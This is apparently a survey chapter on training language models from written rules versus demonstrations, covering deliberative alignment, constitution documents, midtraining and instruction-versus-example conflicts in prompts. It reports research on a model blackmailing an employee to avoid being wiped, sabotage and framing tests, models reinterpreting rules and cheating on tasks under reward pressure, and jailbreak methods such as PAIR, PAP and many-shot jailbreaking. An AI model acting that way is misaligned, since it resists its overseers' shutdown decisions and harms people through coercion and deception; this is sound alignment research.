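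Xu and colleagues also tested the pair on judging creative and other writing, a task that was not part of its training. The pair chose the preferred text 63.2% of the time, compared with 60.3% for the system with separately trained parts. Guessing would give 50%, so the criteria transferred to a limited extent.

In this method, preference data takes priority over the written criteria. A checklist is rewarded for reproducing people's choices, whether or not those choices were sensible. If annotators keep favouring replies with a US hotline number, the checklist writer could learn to require one. Mu and colleagues instead keep the policy fixed and adjust the weights to fit it. Their method would correct the annotators' habit if the people who wrote the policy had considered users in other countries.

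## A written constitution alongside demonstrations in language models

Rule-based rewards and checklists apply a written standard to a model's answers, but the model usually doesn't see the standard and has to infer it from the scores. Developers can also teach a model the text itself by training it on answers with reasoning based on a policy, or on documents that explain a constitution. They hope the model will then behave well in situations that no demonstration covered.

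### Learning to reason from a policy

An early version of this idea appears in OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which describes the safety training of o1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The training had four steps:

1. The model learned to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. For each safety-related request, a program put the relevant policy text in the prompt, and a model wrote its reasoning and an answer. A reward model with access to the policy filtered the results.
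3. The program removed the policy from the prompts, and the model learned to imitate the remaining reasoning and answers. It now had to recall the policy instead of reading it.
4. In reinforcement learning, the same reward model scored new answers.

In one example, a user used a simple cipher to ask for a payment method the police could not trace. The model decoded the message, recalled the policy on helping people break the law, and refused. o1 resisted such tricks better than the earlier GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. The comparison does not isolate the policy's effect, because o1 reasoned at length before answering and GPT-4o did not.

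Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, tested whether a long list of rules is the best text for a model to reason from. They trained two small open models on answers to 500 hazardous requests. One set of answers contained reasoning from detailed rules, another contained reasoning from a short general rule with example cases, and a third repeated a fixed refusal. The table shows how often two attacks then obtained harmful answers. In PAIR, another language model keeps rewording the request, and in PAP the request comes with a misleading justification.

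| Training | Llama-3-8B, PAIR | Llama-3-8B, PAP | Deepthought-8B, PAIR | Deepthought-8B, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 44.4% | 19.4% | 84.0% | 48.7% |
| Fixed refusal | 37.1% | 9.0% | 51.4% | 6.1% |
| Detailed rules | 38.0% | 15.0% | 79.9% | 39.7% |
| Short rule and cases | 30.5% | 12.2% | 78.6% | 31.1% |

The cases beat the detailed rules in every column, though in one column by only about a point. The fixed refusal stopped more attacks in three columns, but it also taught the models to refuse many harmless requests. Jin and colleagues think that a detailed list draws a model's attention to the listed hazards and away from others. A rule against writing attack code would also stop a model from helping a lecturer whose students practise on a website built for the course. Larger models may handle long policies better.

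Other work favours training on reasoning over training on refusals. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) found that models trained only to refuse did poorly against unfamiliar attacks and that reasoning with guidelines helped, although the best alternatives did better on some attacks. *SpecAlign* (2026) generates preference data directly from long policy documents, focusing on cases near the boundary of a rule. This improved compliance without making models overcautious. However, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) finds that some unsafe behaviour from the base model remains after such training.

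### Three tests of misconduct

A safety policy mostly covers requests from users. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude models behave when they act on their own with software tools, using three fictional scenarios that each offer the model an unethical way to reach its goal.

In the blackmail test, the model has a goal such as serving American interests. It reads in company emails that an employee, Kyle, is about to wipe it and is having an affair. It can threaten to reveal the affair or accept the company's decision. In the other tests, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The misconduct rate is the share of attempts in which the model takes the unethical option. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of attempts.

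Kutasov and colleagues blame distribution shift. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools, so it did not cover a model acting alone. They think the model then fell back on what it had learned from internet text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

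### Adding reasons to correct conduct

The most direct remedy is to demonstrate the right behaviour in similar scenarios. The researchers had Claude generate thousands of these and kept the responses in which it declined the unethical option. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets and averaged its misconduct over the three tests. Size is in tokens, which are words or parts of words:

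| Training set | Size | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Correct conduct in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Correct conduct with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

About 10,000 demonstrations of correct conduct removed only a third of the misconduct, even though the demonstrations closely resembled the tests. Using the preference model from Claude's ordinary training to choose the demonstrations worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think this model, which had learned from judgements of answers, was poor at evaluating such situations.

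To get demonstrations with ethical reasoning, the researchers added an instruction to the prompt while Claude wrote its responses and removed it before training, much as OpenAI had done with its policy. The best instruction, three sentences long, told the model to be open about its uncertainty, to follow established rules, and to object openly to unjust ones while leaving the final decision to people. It contained no text from Claude's constitution, so the fall from 15% to 3% is evidence for demonstrating ethical reasoning but not for training on the constitution.

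The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the instruction changed what the AI did in the demonstrations. In a published sample, the AI refuses to falsify performance data, but it also plans to document the problem and raise it through proper channels. In a sample written without the instruction, the AI also rejects sabotage, but most of its reasoning is about its performance goals. The better demonstrations thus gave the model an acceptable alternative as well as reasons for choosing it. Separating the two would require deleting the reasons while keeping the actions unchanged. The researchers did rule out the number of demonstrations as an explanation, because the results were similar when they cut a selection of the sets to 8,000 each.

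### Advice rewritten against the constitution

In the advice set, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automatic defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude discusses an earlier blackout, suggests different levels of approval for different risks, and declines to choose the threshold because that decision belongs to the people responsible for the grid.

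The advice set, with 3 million tokens, did as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios similar to the tests. The model trained on it also had the best overall score for misconduct on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a much wider range of situations. Training on scenarios close to the tests did not improve results on that assessment. Such training can therefore raise test scores without fixing misbehavior in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never chose blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

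The constitution entered the advice set at several points:

1. Claude derived principles from the constitution and invented a dilemma for each.
2. It wrote the user's message, then rewrote it to sound more natural.
3. It answered with a relevant part of the constitution in its prompt.
4. A new copy of Claude compared the answer with the relevant section and rewrote it to fit better.

When the user's message was not rewritten, misconduct rose to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Leaving out the last step raised it to 19%, close to the 22% rate for the model without this training.

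The constitution alone cannot explain that large effect, because the first drafts also came from a prompt containing part of the constitution, and they barely helped. In the last step, Claude had both the constitution as a standard and a second attempt at the answers. Revising them for general quality, without the constitution, might have kept some of the benefit, but Kutasov and colleagues report no such comparison. The result does show that some demonstrations can help far more than others on the same subject.

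It also shows one way to settle a disagreement between rule and demonstration before training starts. When a draft departed from the constitution, Claude changed the draft. Innes and Ramamoorthy instead left the compromise to the robot's training.

### Documents about the constitution and stories about AIs

Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents instead of conversations. Claude wrote the documents, which included blog posts, podcast transcripts and academic papers. They all discussed the constitution, and some criticized it. Further training on ordinary chats then turned the base models into assistants.

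Training on more than 300 million tokens of such documents, including some stories, cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. Training on a large mixture with more emphasis on stories cut it from 65% to 19%. These rates can't be compared with the 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, because they cover only the blackmail test and the models had received much less safety training.

In an early experiment, 14 million tokens of fiction about well-behaved AIs clearly reduced misconduct without any other documents. In later work, adding about 12,000 stories to the constitution documents reduced the rates of blackmail and other misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none targeted the tests. They described the AI's thoughts as it set boundaries or dealt with criticism.

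How much the stated principles contributed is harder to determine. In the early experiment, the model that wrote the stories had the constitution in its prompt, so the principles shaped the fiction even where no character mentioned them. Kutasov and colleagues accept that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked. They did not compare stories written with and without the constitution.

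Some evidence suggests that learning the text itself matters. The experimental models that answered factual questions about the constitution more accurately also chose blackmail less often. But larger sets of documents improved both, so the correlation does not prove that knowledge of the text caused the better behaviour. When the researchers converted the documents into questions and answers, the models learned fewer facts and were more likely to invent details about the constitution.

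A model can also learn the constitution as a description of someone else. After document training, the models answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently. The difference remained after training on good demonstrations, and Claude Opus 4.5 showed it too.

### The same rules with different justifications

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on three constitutions that had the same five rules but justified them differently. The rules included "avoid harm", "be honest" and a preference for certain cheeses. The first constitution gave no reasons. The second stated that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them. The third derived the other rules from loyalty to America, so the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depended on the world's trust.

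The three models differed little in misconduct, honesty or ability. This need not contradict Kutasov and colleagues, because all three had also learned from demonstrations that included reasoning about how the constitution applied to a question. The experiment varied the justification of the rules, while Anthropic's varied how much ethical reasoning the demonstrations contained. Practice in applying a rule may matter more than a general argument for it. But the test used only one small model and one training run per constitution. A justification based on the harm to victims might also have worked better than one based on American interests, which are an odd reason for not hurting people.

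### Does the effect survive reinforcement learning?

Language models usually go through reinforcement learning after imitation, and it could undo what they learned from a constitution. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model:

- ordinary chat and task data only
- constitution documents, then the same ordinary data
- constitution documents, then good demonstrations of harmless behaviour
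- constitution documents, then good answers about the model's values

All four versions then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. Throughout this training, the versions that behaved better at the start kept their lead on the misconduct tests, the questions about the constitution and the automated assessment. In a separate experiment, misconduct fell somewhat faster when the training conversations included descriptions of software tools, even though the model never needed to use them.

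In these experiments, the reward and the constitution favoured the same behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would protect a model from rewards that encourage cheating. Khursheed and colleagues tested that kind of conflict by rewarding their models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. The original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8% of new requests of this kind before this training and 82% after 60 steps. The models with a constitution reached 60% after 60 steps and about the same level as the original model after 120. They still reached 65% when a judge also rewarded them for following the constitution on some of the other prompts.

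The rule against harm did not explain the delay, because a model whose constitution omitted that rule was slowed about as much. The models could still recall the rule, but they reinterpreted it to allow the behavior that was rewarded. Their reasoning claimed that the rules did not apply in 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. In one example, the reason given was that an improvised knife was "just a small weapon".

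The damage was partly confined to the rewarded behaviour. Lying increased in the original model but barely increased in the models with a constitution. After separate training that rewarded cheating on programming tasks, the models with a constitution also learned to cheat on those tasks, but they cheated about half as often as the original on unrelated writing tasks. Khursheed and colleagues chose extreme rewards, so the results show what can happen under strong pressure, not what ordinary training does.

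Anthropic's production models provide further but less specific evidence. The company reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. However, those models also benefited from other improvements, and any trained on internet text from after the test was published may have been exposed to descriptions of it. Kutasov and colleagues add that they ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized models, that their tests cover a limited set of situations, and that they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in others.

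### Stories that did not teach a specification

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, gives less encouraging evidence about training on documents. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining on internet text and the training that turns a model into an assistant. OpenAI took a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models, and made three versions. The first trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AIs behaved well, the second trained on the same number in which AIs behaved badly, and the third skipped midtraining. All three then learned mathematics, coding and reasoning through imitation and reinforcement learning, without any safety training.

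The effects faded as the tests moved away from the documents:

- Multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios. The version with good examples did best and the one with bad examples did worst. The gap was smaller for questions based on a textbook.
- Conversations. The two versions with extra documents scored about the same on five of seven tests, and neither did worse than the version without them. Good examples led to less blackmail, but bad examples led to better answers on a test of concern for human well-being.
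- Tasks with tools. On average, the three versions did not differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that documents of both kinds may have helped in conversations by making the model more aware of AI misconduct as a subject.

This is only an indirect test of a written constitution, because the documents described what fictional AIs did and why but did not teach a specification. One of the conversation tests measured compliance with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, but the documents did not explain those rules. OpenAI lists teaching models a specification among the alternatives it has not tried. The closest comparison is with Anthropic's stories.

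The training that followed is a more likely cause of the different outcomes than the amount of text, because both companies used more than 300 million tokens. Anthropic next trained its models on general chat data with some examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, and then used reinforcement learning that rewarded harmlessness. OpenAI deliberately left out such training to isolate the effect of the documents. Its result therefore suggests that stories about good AIs work poorly by themselves, but it does not show how well they would work together with demonstrations.

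### Introducing the constitution earlier

OpenAI also suggests that documents might have more effect earlier in training. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this with a constitution in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026). They had a language model write short first-person comments, guided by the constitution, on passages from about 10% of the documents in a pretraining set. They trained one model with these comments spread throughout pretraining and another with the same comments only at the end. Both models then learned from the same 300,000 demonstrations, whose answers contained similar comments.

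The model trained on the comments from the start chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often than the other model, and scored 14 points higher on the harder questions about the constitution. With a smaller model and a fifth of the text, the advantages were only about 4 and 7 points. Adding the comments at the end worked at least as well as including them from the start against attempts to trick the model into harmful answers.

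Most of the benefit on moral dilemmas disappeared when Minder and colleagues replaced the matching answers in the demonstrations with ordinary ones, so the written principles and the demonstrations had to fit together, as in Anthropic's best results. But the models had only 3 billion parameters and were not trained with reinforcement learning, and the researchers measured which option a model assigned a higher probability, not what it did when acting on its own.

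### A few demonstrations against a charter

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a direct test of rules against examples. Its models assign trading ships' crews to voyages in an invented world. A charter requires them to choose the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year. The rival principle is to choose the cheapest.

Suppose crew A asks for 100 coins and has made nine voyages, while crew B asks for 150 and has made four. Someone following the charter would choose B, and someone following the profit rule would choose A. If B asked for 90, both would choose B, so a demonstration of that choice would not show which principle was being followed.

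The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a large open model, on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then on 8,192 ambiguous demonstrations. In new cases where the principles conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The documents had therefore determined a choice that the demonstrations left ambiguous. But when 164 (2%) of the demonstrations showed the cheapest crew winning contrary to the charter, the rate fell to 13%.

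This is less strange than the 2% figure suggests, because the other 98% of the demonstrations carried no information about which principle to follow, so every informative example favoured profit. It is still worrying for developers, who can't check every demonstration in a large training set. The model also became more sensitive to price, following the charter less often as doing so became more expensive. It treated the charter as something money could outweigh, much as the reward learner in the grid world had treated the ban on lava. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its rules would not have exposed the change.

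Rules that appeared only in the documents also transferred poorly. In another experiment, all the demonstrations obeyed the charter but illustrated only five of its seven clauses. The model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not been trained on documents about the charter. With a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the documents described the two clauses in general terms instead of giving worked examples. In a similar test with an invented programming language, models followed the undemonstrated rules less often as training on demonstrations of the other rules continued.

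Reinforcement learning weakened the charter's influence further. In a model that answered without written reasoning, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when ambiguous demonstrations followed, but by only 8 points when reinforcement learning on the same kind of task followed instead. When the model trained on the charter reasoned in writing, it often discussed the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, and still chose the cheapest crew.

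Baines and colleagues mostly ran each condition once, on simple tasks, and they expect AI companies to have better methods than the public ones they used. Assigning crews is also very different from deciding whether to blackmail someone. But their experiments deliberately used demonstrations that conflicted with the written rules, which the experiments at Anthropic did not, and a small number of clear examples overrode a very large amount of text.

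## Prompts in which the instruction and the examples disagree

A rule and a set of examples can also conflict within a single conversation. Language models adapt to the text they are given without any change to their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This is called in-context learning. So when later answers in a chat contradict the instruction at its start, the model may follow either. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, measured how many contrary answers it takes before a model stops following the instruction.

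### Fifty answers against one instruction

Each test conversation has three parts:

1. The user gives an instruction, such as to translate every question into Russian, and asks a first question.
2. The researchers write between 1 and 50 answers on the model's behalf. All of them break the instruction in the same way, for example by translating into French. The user keeps asking questions and never objects.
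3. The user asks one more question, and the model writes its own answer.

Five of the instructions have a fixed output, meaning that the model must give the same short phrase every time. In one, it should answer "USA" to every question, but all the earlier answers are "EU". Eight others set a full task, such as translating, writing code in JavaScript instead of Python, or answering in a casual style instead of an academic one. Camassa and Shiller tested 13 models on 12 conversation lengths, with 35 sets of questions for each. The table shows how often some of the models followed the instruction, averaged over all lengths:

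| Model | Fixed outputs | Full tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 19% |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |
| Mean of all 13 models | 27% | 43% |

On fixed outputs, one contrary answer was enough to make four models follow the instruction 50% of the time or less, and three were enough for nine models. Llama 3.3 still followed the instruction 95% of the time after 50 contrary answers, and Camassa and Shiller could not explain why. Scores on a difficult science test and a test of instruction-following did not significantly predict which models would keep following the instruction.

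The averages are useful for comparing models but do not predict how often an instruction fails in ordinary use. Half of the 12 lengths have eight or fewer contrary answers, so a model that followed the instruction after up to eight contrary answers, but never after more, would score 50%.

Longer conversations also put more text between the instruction and the final question. Camassa and Shiller did not include a control in which the intervening answers neither followed nor broke the instruction, so this distance may explain part of the effect. It probably does not explain the whole effect, because *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found that a model's earlier replies influence its later ones even when length is controlled.

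### Why full tasks were easier

Eleven of the 13 models followed instructions more often on full tasks than on fixed outputs. A full task requires the model to use the content of the question, and its answers also vary from one turn to the next. To find out which of these mattered, Camassa and Shiller gave three models two further kinds of instruction:

- Classification. The model labels each question "science" or "humanities", but every earlier answer is "economics". It must read the question, but its answers hardly vary.
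- Random facts. The model ignores the question and writes one to three sentences about animals, while the earlier answers are about geography, or the other way round. The answers vary, but the question doesn't matter.

| Instruction | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| Classification | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Random facts, average of both topics | 41% | 87% | 62% |
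| Full tasks | 38% | 57% | 70% |

Reading the question only slightly helped Gemma and GPT-5.2 follow the instruction, while writing varied sentences helped a great deal. Camassa and Shiller conclude that models are more likely to follow the instruction when the answers vary. They suggest this is because a model can continue a run of identical answers by copying, which is harder when each answer is different.

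The results for Llama don't fit this explanation. Its score fell from 99% on fixed outputs to 62% on random facts, although the paper describes its scores as close to the maximum on both follow-up tests. The random facts were also longer than the other answers, so length may have helped as well as variety. A test with long but identical answers could separate the two effects.

### Instructions that suit or oppose a model's values

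Four of the fixed outputs form two pairs. In one pair, the instruction is to say "I love being helpful" while the examples say "I hate being helpful", or the reverse. The other pair does the same with statements that the earth is round or flat. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instructions that agreed with its trained values and knowledge 87% of the time, and the instructions that contradicted them 6% of the time. Across all models, the average gap was only 12 percentage points, and several models showed no gap.

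Reversing a pair changes the pattern as well as the instruction, so the gap combines two effects. Opus averaged 49% over all five fixed outputs, which implies a score of about 60% for the neutral choice between "USA" and "EU". Its training therefore seems to have raised the score by about 27 points when the training favoured the instruction and lowered it by about 54 when the training favoured the pattern.

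The effect was much less consistent in longer answers. When the models had to express a liking or a dislike for being helpful in replies about everyday preferences, Opus followed the two instructions at rates one point apart. Kimi K2 followed the instruction to express dislike 51 points more often than the instruction to express liking. A developer therefore can't count on a model's values to make it follow a well-meant instruction when the examples contradict it.

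### What reasoning changes

Camassa and Shiller tested two models with and without written reasoning before the answer. With reasoning, Hermes-4 improved from 2% to 68% on fixed outputs and from 4% to 60% on full tasks. GPT-5.2 improved from 57% to 92% on full tasks.

Reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score on fixed outputs by between 36 and 54 points, depending on which of the paper's figures are right. Without reasoning, the score is 10% in the main results but 17% in the comparison with reasoning. The paper does not explain the difference. The 17% matches GPT-5.2's score on the classification test, so someone may have copied the wrong row. With reasoning, the score is 64% in one table and 53% in another.

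Three published examples show how Hermes could reason about the conflict and still follow the pattern:

- After 43 French translations, it noticed that the user had asked for Russian. It decided that the user had probably meant French and that the instruction was a mistake.
- When told to say "I hate being helpful", it concluded from the earlier answers that its programming did not allow negative statements.
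- When told to answer "USA", it identified the earlier "EU" answers as errors, decided to correct them, and then answered "EU".

Only the last example is clearly a failure to carry out a decision. The first is an interpretation of what the user wanted, and it might have been correct in a real conversation.

### Predicting their own answers

In a separate test on fixed outputs, the researchers asked each model before the final question whether it would follow the instruction or the pattern. The predictions were right 83.5% of the time, but always predicting the pattern would have been right 73.2% of the time, because the models followed the instruction in only 26.8% of these trials.

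The models predicted that they would follow the instruction in 14.3% of trials. Llama 3.3 was the furthest off, predicting that it would follow the instruction 13.8% of the time but actually following it 93.1% of the time. Asking for a prediction also changed how some models behaved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the instruction 41% of the time normally but 14% after making a prediction, while GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10% to 33%. Asking a model whether it will follow an instruction is therefore an unreliable way to find out.

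### Two rules inside one model

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and components called attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, traced what happens in these layers when one example contradicts the others. In one task, the model had to infer a hidden arithmetic operation. For instance, "4 ? 2 = 6" and "5 ? 3 = 8" point to addition, while the corrupted example "3 ? 4 = 12" points to multiplication.

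A single corrupted example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy still fell when seven correct examples surrounded the corrupted one. When the corrupted example changed Qwen3-4B's answer from right to wrong, the wrong answer used the corrupted operation 81% of the time.

The researchers then looked for each rule inside the models. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to detect the rules from a layer's internal values. The probes detected both the correct and the corrupted rule, most clearly in the early and middle layers. They also converted each layer's values into the answer the model would give if processing stopped there. With this method, confidence in either rule appeared only in the late layers. In the latest layer they show, the correct rule had a probability of 0.39 and the corrupted one 0.22, compared with 0.53 and 0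 when every example was correct.

They link this to two groups of attention heads. Some heads in the early and middle layers attend heavily to particular positions, and their output changes sharply if the example there is wrong. Others, in late layers, reduce their support for the correct rule. Disabling five to ten heads from either group raised accuracy by up to a relative 11%, for example from 50% to 55.5%, whereas disabling random heads lowered it. For Qwen3-4B the gain was at most 2%, so these heads explain only part of the problem.

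All four models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the examples in the prompts conflicted with each other, not with an instruction. A similar process might explain why Hermes stated the instruction correctly but still answered "EU", but the experiment did not test this.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, gave models prompts containing both written definitions and examples. In one prompt, "big" adds the ending -or to a made-up word, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak. An example shows that "big one zud" is zud-or-um, and the model must then form "big many wug". The definitions give wug-or-nak, while copying the closest example gives wug-or-um. Of 17 models, six clearly favoured the copied answer, eight favoured the correct one and three were in between. The example is consistent with the definitions, so a model can fail to follow a written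 rule even when nothing in the prompt contradicts it.

### One sentence that changes an instruction

The contrary evidence can be as short as one sentence. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B to interpret one word as another, then added a sentence without explaining why it was there. They tested 870 ordered pairs made from 30 words.

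Suppose the instruction is to read "letter" as "mouse", and the model must complete "The cat chased the tiny gray …". On average, such an instruction raised the probability of the substitute word ("letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary word from 18% to 2%. The next table adapts the researchers' illustration to show what an added sentence did:

| Added sentence | What it suggests | Effect on the instruction |
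|---|---|---|
| The letter eats crumbs. | "Letter" means mouse, as instructed | Almost none |
| The letter came by post. | "Letter" keeps its ordinary meaning | Weakens it |
| The mouse eats crumbs. | The animal is still called "mouse" | Reverses it |
| The mouse came by post. | "Mouse" means letter | Reverses it |

Without the instruction, the same sentences barely changed the model's answers. Their effect depended on how they related to the instruction. An ordinary remark about a mouse canceled the new usage, even though it didn't mention the instruction.

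Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge that a reversal doesn't necessarily mean the model failed to follow the instruction. The instruction is about how to read a word, but the test measures which word the model writes. Someone who agreed to read "letter" as "mouse" could reasonably keep writing "mouse". The study also covers only one model, from an older generation.

### Newer models and more realistic conflicts

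The closest tests of newer models use a different kind of conflict. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,500 prompts with several examples of a false rule, followed by a question that calls for the true answer. For example, a prompt might contain someone's theory that heavy objects fall faster, followed by worked examples of the theory and a question about real objects. The prompt does not include a statement that the theory is wrong.

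GPT-5.6 Sol was the only one of six recent models to give the true answer more often than the answer that fitted the examples (50% of the time versus 40%). Four others, including Kimi K3, gave the true answer in 33–40% of cases, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 13%. Li and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt for Qwen3 models that had not yet been trained as assistants. Removing the examples, which followed the false rule, raised the share of true answers by 30 points, but removing the statement of that rule raised it by only 7.5.

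In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave pairs of conflicting instructions to 14 open models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families. The models followed the first instruction 72–95% of the time when both were in the same message, but 23–63% of the time when they were in separate messages. Qwen 3 models usually followed the later message, which supports the suspicion that distance contributed to Camassa and Shiller's results. By a keyword count, at most 2.9% of replies to a conflicting pair pointed out the conflict.

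In ordinary programming work, contradiction had less effect on whether models followed instructions. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 sessions with Claude models, mostly Sonnet 4.6. A configuration file told the model to begin every function with a particular comment. Adding a second file that forbade such comments had no detectable effect on compliance. But within a session, the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each additional function, and much of the decline came within the first three or four functions. Each omission gave the model another example of a function without the comment, but McMillan did not test whether such examples caused the decline.

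### When the examples are the better guide

Camassa and Shiller count every answer that follows the pattern as a failure, but a person might disagree about some of the conversations. If a user asks for Russian, receives French 43 times and carries on without complaint, either the user is happy with French or nobody is reading the answers. People often revise a request without saying so. Goworek and Dubossarsky describe someone who says "Put the kettle on" and then asks whether there is any orange juice left. The listener understands that the speaker may no longer want tea.

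How much weight examples deserve depends largely on who wrote them. Suppose a user asks for dates "in the standard format" and supplies five samples written as "5 March 2026". The user's own samples show what the vague phrase means, so the model should copy their format. It should probably do so even if the instruction asked for numbers only, since five consistent samples are less likely to be a slip than one sentence. The model's own earlier answers are much weaker evidence, because they may repeat its first mistake.

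In Camassa and Shiller's prompts, the contrary answers appear to be the model's own. In another test, they told six models that the researchers had written those answers and that the instruction still applied. Five models then obeyed more often, with Gemma-3 12B rising from 14% to 54%, but Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 52%. Camassa and Shiller attribute this drop to noise, but it is too large for that, given 15 conversations at each of many lengths. The explanation may have confused Llama 3.3 about whether the researchers still controlled its own answer.

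A clear statement from the user is better evidence of what they want than a pattern in the examples. In *IHEval* (2025), models scored 84.2 when a user changed the request partway through a conversation, close to the 85.9 they scored in a reference test without a conflict. When the evidence is less clear, the model can follow the more likely reading and mention the other, for example by translating into French and asking whether the user still wants Russian. Tests that accept only an exact phrase don't allow this.

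Some instructions should hold regardless of the examples. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which the assistant answers harmful requests, so that the model continues the pattern. The examples may show exactly what the user wants, but the developer wrote the rule so that the model would refuse such requests.

### Why training is a separate question

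Examples in a prompt don't affect the next conversation, because they leave the weights unchanged. Training on 50 conversations in which a user asks for Russian and gets French would make French more likely after every such request, even in new conversations with no examples. A model that resists the pattern in a prompt might still learn it quickly in training. Camassa and Shiller did not train their models on the contrary answers, so their results don't establish whether Llama 3.3 would resist the pattern as strongly in training.

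When an instruction and examples conflict in a prompt, the model can compare them directly. In the trading-ship experiment by Baines and colleagues, however, the model learned the charter and the demonstrations in separate stages of training and never had to reconcile them in one text.

How a model handles conflicting prompts depends on its training. Camassa and Shiller tested the open model OLMo 3.1 at three stages of training. After it was trained to imitate good answers, it followed instructions in 4% of full tasks. Training on preference data raised this to 22%, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers did not raise it further. Li and colleagues found that methods that train a model to follow examples more closely can lower its share of true answers by up to 15 percentage points. When they mixed in cases where the examples did not apply, the share rose by an average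 of 9 points.

Such training can also have narrow effects. Yang and colleagues continued training a small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, and replaced 3% of the text with exercises in combining defined word endings. The probability the model gave to the copied answer, relative to the correct one, fell from 82% to almost zero. Ordinary passages that contained definitions had no such effect. Exercises on other kinds of definition improved the model's use of made-up category labels by 17.6 points on one test, but it still copied the word endings as before.

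## The rule and the demonstrations treated as uncertain evidence

How much weight a robot or a car should give an example that contradicts a written rule depends on where the example came from, as it does with a prompt. A demonstrator may break the rule because their hand slipped or because the rule lacks a needed exception. The two violations can look identical in a recording, but the learner should ignore the slip and learn the exception. Some researchers therefore treat both the written rule and the demonstrations as fallible evidence of what people want.

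### Why a rule and a demonstration disagree

Suppose a robot arm must keep a coffee cup at least 1 m from a laptop, and a recorded path passes at 0.9 m. There are at least five possible causes:

| Cause | What might have happened | What to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator's mistake | The person's hand slipped | The rule, and the rest of the recording |
| Incomplete rule | The desk is too narrow to leave 1 m | The demonstration, on narrow desks |
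| Faulty sensor or definition | The true distance was 1.1 m, or the sensor measured from the arm's elbow | Neither, until someone corrects the measurement |
| Changed environment | The laptop stood elsewhere during the recording | The rule on distance, and the recording on grip and speed |
| Different wishes | The laptop's owner wants distance and the coffee drinker wants speed | Neither, because someone must decide between the two people |

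The pattern of violations can help identify their cause. Slips tend to be scattered across people and places. An incomplete rule produces violations in one kind of situation, such as on narrow desks, whoever is steering. A faulty sensor affects recordings from one device, and a changed environment affects recordings made before a certain date. If people want different things, the violations vary from person to person.

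Neither the fixed weight that Innes and Ramamoorthy used for their robot arm nor NAVSIM's human-reference filter takes the cause of a violation into account.

### Evidence of an objective that nobody can see

The Bayesian treatment assumes that people have an objective, represented by a reward, which the learner can't observe directly. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, take the exponential model that inverse reinforcement learning uses for demonstrated paths and apply it to everything a person does to guide a robot, so that every choice gives evidence of this reward:

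probability of a choice = exp(β × its reward) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

The formula has three ingredients:
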